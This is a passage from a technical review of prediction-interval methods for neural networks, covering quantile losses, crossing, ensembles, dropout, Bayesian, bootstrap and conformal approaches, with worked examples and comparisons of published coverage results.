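White wine was harder, and on 3,763 test wines the equal-tailed intervals covered between 89.3% and 92.7%, depending on the grid, against a target of 95%. Moving each end of the interval outwards by one grid point raised coverage every time, but with the same networks coverage passed 95% only on the coarsest grid. That grid had five points, so one step was a quarter of the range of training scores, and the average interval was 4.88 score points long. Networks with a single layer of 50 units reached 95.2% with 200 grid points and a length of 4.12, but fell short of 95% on four of the other five grids. A user with only the training data would not know which of these grids to choose.

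## How can a network learn the ends of the interval directly?

A prediction interval needs only two quantiles, so estimating the whole distribution first can be unnecessary. A network can output the two quantiles directly if each output is trained with a loss whose average is smallest at its quantile. Statisticians have used such a loss for linear models since the 1970s.

### The pinball loss

Write τ for the level of the quantile, so that τ = 0.95 for the upper end of an equal-tailed 90% interval. If the network outputs q and the outcome is y, the pinball loss is

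τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for an outcome one unit above the output and 0.05 for an outcome one unit below. Training therefore pushes the output up until few outcomes lie above it. At τ = 0.5, the two losses are equal, and the best output is the median.

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, give a short derivation of the general case. Fix the input x and raise q slightly. Each outcome below q now costs 1 − τ more per unit, and each outcome above q costs τ less. Outcomes fall below q with probability F(q|x), so the average loss changes at the rate

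(1 − τ)F(q|x) − τ(1 − F(q|x)) = F(q|x) − τ.

As q increases, the average loss falls while F(q|x) is less than τ and rises once F(q|x) is greater than τ. It is smallest at the conditional quantile, where F(q|x) = τ.

Five blood pressures, 112, 118, 121, 125 and 139, can be used to check this at τ = 0.7. Three of the five (60%) are at most 121 and four (80%) are at most 125, so the 70% quantile is 125. The average pinball loss is also lowest at q = 125, where it is 3.4, compared with 3.8 at 121, 3.9 at 130 and 4.8 at 139. The loss changes by 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 per unit of q between 121 and 125, and by 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 between 125 and 139. If the highest pressure were 200 instead of 139, the best output would still be 125, although the mean would rise by about 12.

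### Two levels, or all of them

For an equal-tailed interval, the network has two outputs, l(x) and u(x), and the loss for each example is the pinball loss of l at level α/2 plus the pinball loss of u at level 1 − α/2. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. For the exponential and two-peaked distributions of the previous sections, the best outputs are the ends of the correct equal-tailed intervals, though the interval for the two-peaked distribution doesn't show the empty stretch between the peaks. *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks* (Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb, 2020) adds a third output for the median, so the same network also gives a point prediction.

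A network with two outputs gives intervals for only one value of α. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz make the quantile level τ an input, so that the network computes f(x, τ). At every training step, they draw a new τ between 0 and 1 for each example and apply the pinball loss at that level. The user can then compute f(x, 0.05) and f(x, 0.95), or any other pair. This network estimates the whole distribution, because evaluating f(x, τ) at a random τ simulates an outcome, as a conditional generator does.

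Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested 95% intervals on eight data sets against five other methods, and accepted only models whose coverage on validation data was between 92.5% and 97.5%. Only their own method, a quantile network, and a mean-variance network, which outputs a mean and a variance, produced acceptable models on all eight. The quantile network's intervals were shorter than the mean-variance network's on five data sets, equally long on one and longer on two. Their conclusion that the quantile network finds the narrowest well-calibrated intervals is a little generous, because its test coverage was below 95% on seven of the eight data sets. On the Boston housing data, where its intervals were shorter by the largest margin (0.36 compared with 0.55), it covered 92% of outcomes and the mean-variance network covered 94%.

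### Quantile crossing

True quantiles never decrease as the level rises, but a network's estimates can. For the same patient, a network might put the 5% quantile at 124 and the 10% quantile at 122. This is called quantile crossing, and in a bad case it puts the interval's upper end below its lower end. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) notes this risk in an earlier method that trains a separate network for each level. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz greatly reduced crossing by training all levels in one network, but Kivaranovic and colleagues object that this still doesn't guarantee a lower end below the upper one.

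The usual remedy is to let the network output one quantile and the gaps to the others. Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen (2020), in *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks*, take the raw outputs h₁, h₂, … and compute

q₁ = h₁, and qⱼ = qⱼ₋₁ + ln(1 + exp(hⱼ)) for each later level.

The logarithm is positive whatever hⱼ is, so the quantiles cannot cross at any input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. If the raw outputs for the 5%, 50% and 95% levels are 109, 14 and −2, the gaps are 14.0 and 0.13, and the quantiles are 109, 123 and 123.13. Madrid Padilla and colleagues preferred this method to estimating the quantiles separately and sorting them afterwards, because it worked better in practice.

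Kivaranovic and colleagues use a gap function that replaces negative values with zero, so two of their quantiles can coincide. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, warn that such functions can produce unreasonable gaps of zero. A gap stuck at zero is also hard to widen in training, because small changes in the raw output then don't affect the loss. Shen, Dai and colleagues instead use a function that equals x + 1 for positive x and exp(x) for negative x, which is always above zero.

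A network that takes the level as an input has no finite list of gaps between quantiles. *Generative Quantile Regression with Variability Penalty* (2023) passes the level through a part of the network with only positive weights, which forces the output to rise with the level. *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022) adds a penalty wherever the output falls as the level rises, which makes crossing less likely but still possible. None of these methods ensures that the quantiles are accurate, and quantiles in the correct order can still give intervals that are far too short.

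### Losses built from coverage and length

Some researchers skip quantiles and train on the two properties that users usually check, coverage and length. Khosravi and colleagues did so in 2011 with their lower-upper bound method. Let W be the average length of the intervals over a set of examples, P the share of outcomes inside them, and r the range of the outcomes. Their loss is

(W/r) · [1 + exp(λ · max(0, 1 − α − P))],

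where λ sets how heavily a shortfall in coverage counts. Because W multiplies everything, the loss is zero when every interval has length zero. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, report that networks occasionally ended up there. They add the two parts instead:

W_c + λ · n/(α(1 − α)) · max(0, 1 − α − P)².

Here n is the number of examples in the batch, and W_c is the average length of only the intervals that contain their outcome, so shrinking an interval that misses its outcome does not reduce the loss. The second term comes from a likelihood. If each outcome falls inside its interval independently with probability 1 − α, the number inside is roughly normal with variance nα(1 − α), and the negative log-likelihood is proportional to the squared deviation of that number from n(1 − α), divided by the variance. Pearce and colleagues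 keep the term only when coverage is below 1 − α.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, fails on this loss. P changes only in jumps, when an end of an interval passes an outcome. A small change in the weights almost always changes only the intervals' length, so training shrinks the intervals without limit. Pearce and colleagues therefore replaced each coverage indicator with a smooth function that rises steeply from 0 to 1 near the ends of the interval.

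They compared groups of five such networks with groups of five mean-variance networks on ten data sets, at a target of 95%. They report that their intervals were 11.6% shorter on average, but this excludes two data sets on which their intervals were longer, though with better coverage. One small data set on yachts, where the reduction was 43%, also raises the average considerably. The average reduction on the other seven is about 7%. On three of the ten data sets, their coverage was only 92% to 94%. Training was also fragile and needed two to ten times as many passes through the data. The loss also provides no point prediction, but *PIVEN* (2020) and an earlier extension added one.

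A more basic problem is that P is an average over inputs. The likelihood argument assumes that every outcome has the same probability of falling inside its interval, as it would under conditional coverage, but the loss uses only the total number that do. The loss therefore doesn't penalise concentrating the misses on one kind of patient, and doing so can reduce the average length. In the earlier example with a quiet and a noisy half, the rule with the smallest average length reaches 90% marginal coverage by under-covering the noisy half. Its W_c is about 6.1, compared with 6.6 for the conditional intervals, so this loss favours it.

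The saving in average length grows as the noise at the hard inputs increases. Suppose 95% of the inputs have noise with standard deviation 1 and the other 5% have noise with standard deviation 100. Conditional 90% intervals have an average length of 19.6. A network could instead return intervals of length zero for the noisy 5% and ±1.94 around the mean for the rest. Marginal coverage would still be 90%, with an average length of 3.7, but the noisy inputs would have no coverage. Shrinking their intervals this way would increase the pinball loss, because its average at each input is smallest at that input's own quantile, whatever the network outputs elsewhere.

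### Orthogonal quantile regression

Quantile networks still under-cover some groups when data are limited, as Feldman and colleagues found in a two-group simulation. Their remedy, orthogonal quantile regression, adds a penalty to the pinball loss based on a property of exact conditional coverage.

Let the random variables V and L be the coverage indicator and the length of the interval. Suppose coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input. Then coverage is also 1 − α among the inputs whose intervals have any given length, so V and L are independent. The outcome has to be continuous for the true quantiles to have this property. With a discrete outcome, such as a count, the probability between two quantiles usually exceeds 1 − α by an amount that varies with the input and may well vary with the length.

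The training loss becomes

average pinball loss + γ · R(L, V),

where R measures the dependence between the lengths and the coverage indicators in a batch, and γ sets its weight. Feldman and colleagues try two measures. One is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. The other is the square root of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero only if L and V are fully independent, whereas correlation can miss nonlinear dependence. Like Pearce and colleagues, they smooth the coverage indicator so that gradient descent can work with it. They use batches of 1,024 examples, because a small batch gives a poor estimate of dependence.

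They also prove that, with unlimited data and a network able to represent the true quantiles, those quantiles remain optimal when the penalty is added. The true quantiles minimise the pinball loss and make the penalty zero, so they minimise the sum for any γ. If they were the only solution without the penalty, they remain the only one with it. Any benefit must therefore come from finite samples, where many networks fit the training data about equally well and the penalty favours some over others.

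The correlation penalty greatly improved coverage in Feldman and colleagues' two-group simulation, which used 7,000 examples with 50 inputs each and averaged results over 30 random splits. Coverage rose from 80% to 87% in the majority and from 66% to 83% in the minority. The majority's intervals hardly lengthened, from 1.59 to 1.62, while the minority's grew from 6.45 to 9.18. Given the simulated noise, correct minority intervals would be about 10 long, so the penalty made up most of the shortfall. When the minority's noise was stronger, the penalty shortened the majority's intervals from 1.88 to 1.71 but still raised their coverage from 81% to 87%, so it must have improved the intervals' positions as well as their lengths.

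The results were less consistent on nine real data sets. The last two columns of the table give the worst-slab gap, which is the difference in percentage points between overall coverage and coverage in the worst slab that a search could find. A slab is the region between two parallel planes in the input space.

| Data set | Coverage, plain | Coverage, orthogonal | Length, plain | Length, orthogonal | Gap, plain | Gap, orthogonal |
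|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook comments 1 | 88.1% | 90.5% | 1.09 | 1.44 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Facebook comments 2 | 87.4% | 91.1% | 1.07 | 1.41 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Blog feedback | 82.9% | 88.9% | 1.36 | 1.64 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Protein structure | 88.4% | 89.1% | 1.88 | 2.03 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Robot arm | 84.6% | 88.6% | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Naval propulsion | 89.9% | 89.5% | 0.56 | 1.49 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
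| Medical spending 19 | 82.4% | 85.2% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Medical spending 20 | 82.8% | 84.3% | 0.86 | 1.03 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Medical spending 21 | 82.5% | 84.1% | 0.86 | 0.99 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The penalty lowered the correlation between coverage and length on all nine data sets, but the networks were trained to do that, so the worst-slab gap is better evidence. This gap shrank on seven data sets, and the six clear improvements were on the data sets where it had been large. The penalty clearly failed on the naval data, where the ordinary network already covered 89.9%. It made the intervals 2.7 times as long, lowered coverage slightly and widened the gap.

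Part of the extra length on the other data sets produced higher coverage. Feldman and colleagues removed this difference in coverage by correcting both methods on held-out data, which brought marginal coverage to about 90% for each. The orthogonal intervals were still longer on every data set, by 6% to 31% on all but the naval data. Conditional coverage is expected to require some extra length. After the correction, the worst-slab gap improved by 24% to 59% on six data sets and worsened by 31% to 77% on the protein, robot and naval data. The more elaborate dependence measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion, did not do better than plain correlation. On six of the nine data sets, networks trained with plain correlation scored better even on the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion, perhaps because Feldman and colleagues could use larger batches with plain correlation.

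Conditional coverage implies independence, but the converse is false. If all intervals have the same length, L is a constant and therefore independent of everything. The constant band from the example with a quiet and a noisy half thus satisfies independence, although it over-covers the quiet half and under-covers the noisy half. The same can happen with intervals of varying length if over-covered and under-covered inputs balance out at each length. During training, the pinball loss discourages such solutions because it is higher for them than for the true quantiles, so the penalty is useful only in combination with this loss. Feldman and colleagues suggest replacing length with another function of the inputs, which would catch failures that length does not reveal. They state that their method has no finite-sample guarantee at individual inputs.

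### What limited data do to learned quantiles

Plain quantile regression has a tendency to under-cover even in ideal conditions. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied a linear model with d normally distributed inputs, n training examples and noise independent of the inputs. The fitted model has the correct form, and there are more examples than inputs. They proved that for τ above 0.5 and small d/n, the learned quantile has coverage of about

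τ − (τ − ½) · d/n,

whatever the distribution of the noise. With ten examples per input, a 90% quantile covers 86%. Bai and colleagues expect the same of two-sided intervals. If each end of a 90% interval, at levels 5% and 95%, loses 4.5 percentage points in this way, the interval covers only 81%.

The main cause is error in the coefficients, which makes the estimated quantile too high at some inputs and too low at others. As with the plug-in interval in the previous section, the low estimates lose more coverage than the high ones gain. In the extreme case where input variables outnumber examples, training leads to a model that passes through every training outcome. If the noise is symmetric, that model's coverage is close to 50% whatever level the researcher asked for.

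The flexibility of neural networks seems to have a similar effect. On six real data sets, Bai and colleagues trained models to predict only the 90% quantile. Linear models covered 89% to 90%, networks with 64 units per layer covered 76% to 89%, and networks with 512 units covered 63% to 88%. The lowest figure came from data on crime in communities, with 100 inputs and 1,599 training examples. When Bai and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the large network at its random starting values, coverage returned to between 88% and 90%. This suggests that the low coverage comes from the number of trained weights rather than the size of the network.

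When a network has many inputs, adding data reduces its error slowly. Madrid Padilla and colleagues proved that the squared error of a suitable quantile network shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs and s measures the smoothness of the true quantile function. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate for all functions of that smoothness. At s = 2, halving the squared error takes 2.4 times as much data with one input and 13 times as much with eleven.

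An error in coverage may raise the loss only slightly, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. For standard normal outcomes at τ = 0.95, the lowest possible average loss is 0.103. An output that is 0.4 too low raises it only to 0.113, yet coverage drops from 95% to 89%. Chen and Li (2026), in *Colorful Pinball*, show that the loss is also weighted wrongly for conditional coverage. If the noise at two inputs has standard deviations of 1 and 3, the same small error in the quantile adds three times as much loss at the quieter input, but nine times as much squared error in coverage. Training therefore gives too little weight to inputs where outcomes are tightly packed around the quantile, and Chen and Li reweight the loss to correct this.

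*Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) examines how quickly coverage bias grows in linear models as inputs are added. With 300 training examples, 10% of outcomes were supposed to fall above the estimated quantile. The actual share was close to 10% with one input, visibly off target with 15 or 30, and more than 20% with 90.

One correction is to train at a more extreme level than the one required. By Bai and colleagues' formula, a model with ten examples per input would need τ = 0.944 to cover 90%. Gibbs and colleagues choose the level by leave-one-out coverage, the share of training outcomes that fall below the predicted quantile when each is left out of the fit in turn. They found a way to compute this from a single fit. The adjustment worked up to about one input for every ten examples. Beyond that, even a level close to 1 left coverage too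 low, and they also had to penalise large coefficients.

Their shortcut relies on the mathematics of linear quantile regression, so a deep network would need retraining for every omitted example. Kivaranovic and colleagues also expect flexible networks to produce intervals that cover too few outcomes, and they use a calibration set to adjust the intervals after training.

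## How does the interval allow for error in the network itself?

A researcher can also correct for limited data by estimating how wrong the network is likely to be at each input and widening the interval accordingly. This needs no separate calibration set, but it relies on assumptions about how networks err.

### Adding the two variances

The noise in a new outcome is independent of the training data, and therefore of the network's error. If the predicted mean μ̂(x) is right on average over training sets, the variances add:

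variance of Y − μ̂(x) = σ²(x) + s²(x),

where σ²(x) is the variance of the noise and s²(x) is the variance of μ̂(x) over repeated training on fresh data. The plug-in interval allows only for σ²(x), which is why it covers too little. If the network also has a systematic error at x, its square adds to the total.

Researchers rarely have new data, so most methods produce several plausible networks from the data they have. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the usual estimates for networks that output a mean and a variance. The average of the networks' variances estimates the noise, and the variance of their means estimates the model uncertainty.

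For example, five networks might predict mean blood pressures of 122, 124, 125, 126 and 128 for one patient, with noise variances of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10. The noise variances average 9, and the means have a variance of 4, so the total variance is 13. The 90% interval is 125 ± 5.93. Noise alone would give 125 ± 4.93, which would contain the outcome only 83% of the time if the error in the predicted mean had a variance of 4.

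Model uncertainty comes from the network's limits and imperfect training. Haußmann and colleagues point out that it also comes from the particular training set and from inputs unlike the training data. Training several networks from different random starting weights shows the effect of chance in training, and training them on resampled data also shows the effect of the particular training set. But if all the networks make the same mistake, their agreement makes the estimated model uncertainty too small.

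### Linearising the network

Linear regression has an exact formula for the model part. Wu and Politis (2024), in *Deep Limit Model-free Prediction in Regression*, use it to show what a plug-in interval leaves out. If the noise is normal with constant spread, the interval is

β̂ᵀx ± t σ̂ √(1 + xᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹x).

Here β̂ holds the fitted coefficients, M has one training input per row, σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise, and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in σ̂. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the noise and the other term for the error in the coefficients.

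For example, a straight line fitted to 20 patients predicts blood pressure from age. The patients' ages have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and σ̂ = 3. The second term is 0.05 at age 50 and 0.50 at age 80. The 90% interval is therefore ±5.33 at age 50 and ±6.37 at age 80, where there are few data. The plug-in interval is ±4.93 at every age.

Hwang and Ding extended this approach to neural networks in 1997. Khaki and Nettleton (2020), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Neural Networks Using Cross Validation*, describe their method as estimating the large-sample variance of the network's predictions and multiplying its square root by a t quantile. In the standard version of the calculation, the researcher trains the network with squared error and then computes the gradient g(x), which records how much the output at x changes when each weight changes slightly. The interval is

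μ̂(x) ± t σ̂ √(1 + g(x)ᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g(x)),

where J has the gradient at one training input in each row. The gradients take the place of the inputs in the linear formula because, close to the fitted weights, the output is nearly linear in the weights.

This requires that training found a good minimum, that the network can represent the true mean, that there is enough data for the weights to be nearly right, and that the noise is normal with constant spread. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples. JᵀJ then has no inverse, and the researcher has to add a penalty on the weights to get an answer. Wu and Politis also note that different weights can produce the same function, so the error in an individual weight has no clear meaning, although the error in the prediction still does.

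### Resampling the training data

The bootstrap imitates fresh data by drawing n examples with replacement from the n training examples. Each resample repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of them. Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks*, describe a common version, the pivot method:

1. Draw B resamples and train a network on each.
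2. At the input x, average the B predictions and compute their variance, which estimates s²(x).
3. Compute each network's squared errors on the examples its resample left out, and average them over all networks to estimate the noise variance.
4. Add the two variances, take the square root, multiply by the normal quantile (1.64 for a 90% interval), and place the result on both sides of the average prediction.

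The method assumes that the total error is normally distributed and that the noise has the same spread everywhere. The percentile method does not assume normality. It adds to each network's prediction at x a randomly chosen error from the examples left out of that network's training data, then takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of the B sums. Contarino and colleagues advise using more than 1,000 resamples because few sums fall in the tails.

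Both methods appear to count the network's error twice. The error on a left-out example already includes the noise and the network's own error, but the methods then add the variation between networks. If the noise variance is 9 and the model variance is 4, the left-out errors have a variance of about 13, and the pivot method adds another 4 to get 17. Its 90% interval is therefore ±6.78 instead of ±5.93, and it would cover 94% of outcomes if the average prediction were only as accurate as a single network's. The average is usually more accurate, which raises coverage further. In 1997, Heskes avoided the double count by subtracting the estimated model variance from the squared held-out errors. He then trained another network on the remainders so that the noise estimate could vary with the input.

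The bootstrap also assumes that the training examples are independent. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested networks trained on snapshots from simulations of moving atoms, where successive snapshots are similar. The bootstrap networks' predictions varied too little to reflect their errors, probably because a resample that leaves out one snapshot usually still includes others almost like it. The other ways of producing several networks differed little from one another.

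### Ensembles with different starting weights

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simpler method, deep ensembles, in 2017. They train several mean-variance networks on all the data, each from different random starting weights, and average the predicted distributions. The interval comes from the quantiles of this average, or from a normal distribution with the total variance computed above.

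The method assumes that the disagreement between the networks is about as large as their error. Nothing guarantees this, because all of them learn from the same examples. Haußmann and colleagues warn that ensembles can underestimate uncertainty if the networks learn similar functions. They describe a variant, the repulsive ensemble, whose training loss includes a penalty for similarity between the networks. The strength of the penalty affects the width of the interval.

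Pooling can still raise coverage substantially. *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025) predicted how sand responds to loading on four data sets. The 95% intervals of single networks had median coverages of 51%, 67%, 53% and 94%, while the pooled intervals covered 96%, 95%, 87% and 100%. On the first data set, the coverage of single networks ranged from 1% to 98%, so the coverage a user got from training only one would have depended on chance.

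Training several networks multiplies the computation required. *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (2026) criticises ensembles for training every network from scratch. This drawback has encouraged researchers to look for ways to get many predictions from one network.

### Dropout kept on at prediction time

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, to limit overfitting. Users normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 leaving it on and running the network many times on the same input, with different units switched off each time. As *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains, they showed that this approximates Bayesian inference. The mean of the runs is the prediction, and their variance estimates the model uncertainty.

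*Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025) describes intervals taken from the quantiles of these runs. If the network outputs only a mean, such an interval leaves out the noise, so it is a confidence interval for the mean. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the model error, correctly estimated from the runs, has a standard deviation of 1. The 90% interval is then ±1.64 and contains the outcome only about 40% of the time. To get a prediction interval, the user has to add the noise variance to the variance of the runs, or add simulated noise to each run before taking quantiles. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant noise variance.

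The amount of spread depends heavily on the dropout rate p, which the researcher chooses. Suppose dropout applies only to the last hidden layer, whose units contribute c₁, c₂, … to the output, and the network divides the surviving contributions by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the output is then

p/(1 − p) · (c₁² + c₂² + …).

If the contributions stay the same, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the standard deviation 50% larger. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so more data narrow the spread only if they change the contributions or lead the researcher to choose a lower rate. *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise found that changing the dropout rate trades interval width against coverage. In the experiments on sand, the 95% intervals of single dropout networks had median coverages of 94% to 100%,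 much better than those of single ensemble members. After pooling, the dropout intervals covered 97% to 100%, more than intended on most of the data sets.

### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian network replaces the single set of fitted weights with a probability distribution over weights. The researcher first chooses a prior, which describes plausible weights before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the training data and rescaling gives the posterior, written p(w|data) for weights w. The predicted distribution averages over it:

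p(y|x, data) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|data) dw.

In practice, the researcher draws many sets of weights from the posterior, simulates an outcome at x from each, and takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcomes. The interval between these quantiles reflects both noise and model uncertainty.

The integral is intractable for deep networks, so researchers approximate the posterior. Variational inference finds the closest match to the posterior within a simple family of distributions, often independent normal distributions for the weights. It is fast but cannot represent posteriors outside that family. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples weights by taking long steps guided by the gradient of the posterior. The distribution of its samples converges to the posterior as the run gets longer, but each step requires several gradients over the full data set. Even an exact posterior guarantees 90% coverage only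 on average over functions drawn from the prior, with noise of the assumed form. Coverage can be lower if the true function is unlikely under the prior.

Haußmann and colleagues compared a variational Bayesian network, a repulsive ensemble, a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model that puts a prior directly on functions) and a network with conformal intervals. They trained all four on a function of one input, using data from a limited range of that input. Within that range, every method's coverage was close to the intended level. When the test points included inputs outside the range, every method's coverage was wrong, and the prediction errors no longer matched the stated uncertainties. A user therefore cannot rely on an ensemble or a posterior to widen its intervals by the right amount for a patient unlike any in the training data.

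### The pertinent interval

The variance sum describes only the size of the total error. In 2015, Politis proposed a resampling method that also estimates the shape of the error's distribution, and called the resulting intervals "pertinent". The prediction error, R = Y − μ̂(x), combines noise and estimation error. Its distribution is unknown, so the researcher simulates it by treating the fitted model as the truth. Each simulation generates new training outcomes from the fitted model, refits the model to them, and records R* = Y* − μ̂*(x), where Y* is an outcome at x simulated from the original fit and μ̂*(x) is the refitted model's prediction. The interval runs from μ̂(x) plus the α/2 quantile of R* to μ̂(x) plus its 1 − α/2 quantile.

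An interval is asymptotically pertinent if R* splits into independent noise and estimation error, just as R does, and both parts have the right distributions in the limit of infinite data. Estimation error shrinks to zero in that limit, so the definition first multiplies it by a factor that grows with the amount of data. Without this factor, an interval that left out estimation error would also meet the definition. An asymptotically pertinent interval is still not guaranteed any particular coverage with finite data.

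Wu and Politis built a neural-network version in 2024. They give each training example a random number Zᵢ and train a network Ĥ(x, z) with squared loss to predict yᵢ from xᵢ and Zᵢ. To simulate an outcome at x, they draw a new Z and compute Ĥ(x, Z). They then run the simulations described above, retraining the network each time.

The justification for this training seems to have a gap. As in the grid method, minimizing squared loss gives the conditional average of the target. Since Zᵢ is independent of the outcome, that average is the same for every Z, so the best network ignores Z and returns the average. With unlimited data, the simulated outcomes would then have no noise. Wu and Politis argue that the network converges to a function that reproduces the true distribution, but that function requires the random number that produced each outcome, which nobody observes and a fresh draw cannot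 replace.

With limited data, a flexible network can use the fixed numbers Zᵢ to memorise outcomes. Its simulations then do vary, but how much depends on how long it trains. This fits Wu and Politis's observation that training for too long makes the intervals contain the outcome too often, which they prevent by stopping early. They also suggest controlling coverage through the number of random inputs per example. In their later paper on the grid method, they report that the 2024 intervals performed better than those of two conditional generators but depend severely on a tuning parameter. The problem lies in the network, and Politis's resampling could still work with a better estimate of the conditional distribution.

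### Bootstrap and conformal intervals in 2022

Contarino and colleagues compared bootstrap intervals with conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from a network's errors on held-out data. They used eleven data sets and aimed for 95% coverage, with 100 test examples in each of ten repetitions. The simplest conformal method, split conformal, trains one network on half of the data and measures its errors on the other half. Their cross-conformal method trained 20 networks, each with a different twentieth of the data held out.

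Averaged over the data sets, the pivot bootstrap with 1,000 networks covered 97.9% of outcomes, cross-conformal 96.6% and split conformal 94.5%. The bootstrap intervals were on average 18% longer than the cross-conformal ones. On the naval propulsion data, which come from a simulator and contain little noise, the bootstrap covered 100%. Counting the network's error twice would explain this. If nearly all of the error comes from the network, double counting doubles the estimated variance and raises the coverage of a 95% interval to at least 99.4%.

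Contarino and colleagues also checked coverage in subgroups of two data sets, using 500 bootstrap networks. In the first, on Boston house prices, the bootstrap covered 98.7% of neighbourhoods away from the Charles River and 95.1% of those beside it. The two conformal methods covered 94.5% and 96.8% away from the river, but only 79.0% and 86.4% beside it. The text and the table differ on which conformal method covered 79.0% and which covered 86.4%. These two figures rest on only 81 test predictions, and some neighbourhoods probably appear more than once. The second data set was on the heating needs of buildings, which they grouped by predicted heating load.

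| Predicted heating load | Pivot bootstrap | Cross-conformal | Split conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 to 20 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| 20 to 30 | 99.1% | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| 30 to 40 | 95.6% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Above 40 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |

Contarino and colleagues attribute the bootstrap's results to its generally wide intervals, which leave room for lower coverage in difficult groups. This is plausible for the house prices, where its intervals were 28% longer than the cross-conformal ones. But width cannot explain why the bootstrap did better than split conformal on heating, where its intervals averaged 2.32 and the split conformal ones 3.48. The bootstrap probably did better there because it averaged hundreds of networks trained on resamples of all the data, while split conformal used one network trained on half of it.

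### Resampling a pretrained network in 2026

Resampling can also give intervals that are much too narrow. Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, tested it on TabPFN-v3, a network pretrained on many data sets. The network takes a training set and new inputs together and returns predictions without changing its weights. Ye and colleagues drew 50 bootstrap resamples of each training set and used the spread of the 50 predicted means at each new input to form a 95% interval.

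These were confidence intervals for the regression function, the true mean outcome at x, not prediction intervals for the outcome. Ye and colleagues could check them because they had simulated the outcomes and knew the true means. The table gives their coverage in four groups of tests, and the last group combined real inputs with simulated outcomes.

| Method | Familiar simulations | New simulations | Stress tests | Real inputs |
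|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of TabPFN-v3 | 59% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| Martingale posterior | 94% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| TabCon | 95% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The martingale posterior is a Bayesian method that uses the network's own predictions to simulate further data. Ye and colleagues trained their system, TabCon, on simulated data to predict the error in TabPFN-v3's estimates. TabCon needed about a fiftieth of the bootstrap's computing time.

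Ye and colleagues suggest that the bootstrap fails because the network's predictions depend on the training set in a highly nonlinear way. Another possible cause is that pretraining biases the network toward certain kinds of functions. This can shift its predictions in the same direction for every resample, which the spread between resamples would not show. Using only 50 resamples makes the interval endpoints imprecise, but that alone would lower coverage by only a few percentage points.

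A prediction interval's coverage would fall less because the interval also includes the noise. If the model errors were normal and centred on zero, 59% coverage would mean that resampling estimated their standard deviation at only about 42% of its true value. With noise of standard deviation 3 and a true model error of standard deviation 2, a 95% prediction interval built from that estimate would still cover about 91% of outcomes. Leaving out model uncertainty would give 90%, so the 50 extra runs would have added about one percentage point.

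## How do held-out data correct the intervals?

Conformal prediction sets the size of the intervals from the network's errors on held-out data, without modelling how the network is likely to err. It guarantees marginal coverage however inaccurate the network is. Researchers who work with neural networks usually choose split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, because it requires training the network only once.

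### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a conformity score S(x, y), which is larger the worse the outcome y fits the network's prediction at x. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |y − μ̂(x)|. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Train the network on the training set.
2. Compute the score of each of the n examples in the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold T, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
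4. For a new input x, return every y with S(x, y) ≤ T.

With the absolute error, step 4 gives the interval μ̂(x) ± T. If the calibration set is so small that k = n + 1, there is no k-th score. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) covers this case by adding an infinite score to the list, which makes the interval the whole number line. For a 90% interval, this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples.

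Suppose a network's predictions for 19 calibration patients miss their blood pressures by these amounts, in increasing order:

0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.0, 3.2, 3.6, 4.1, 4.5, 5.2, 5.8, 6.7, 7.9, 11.4.

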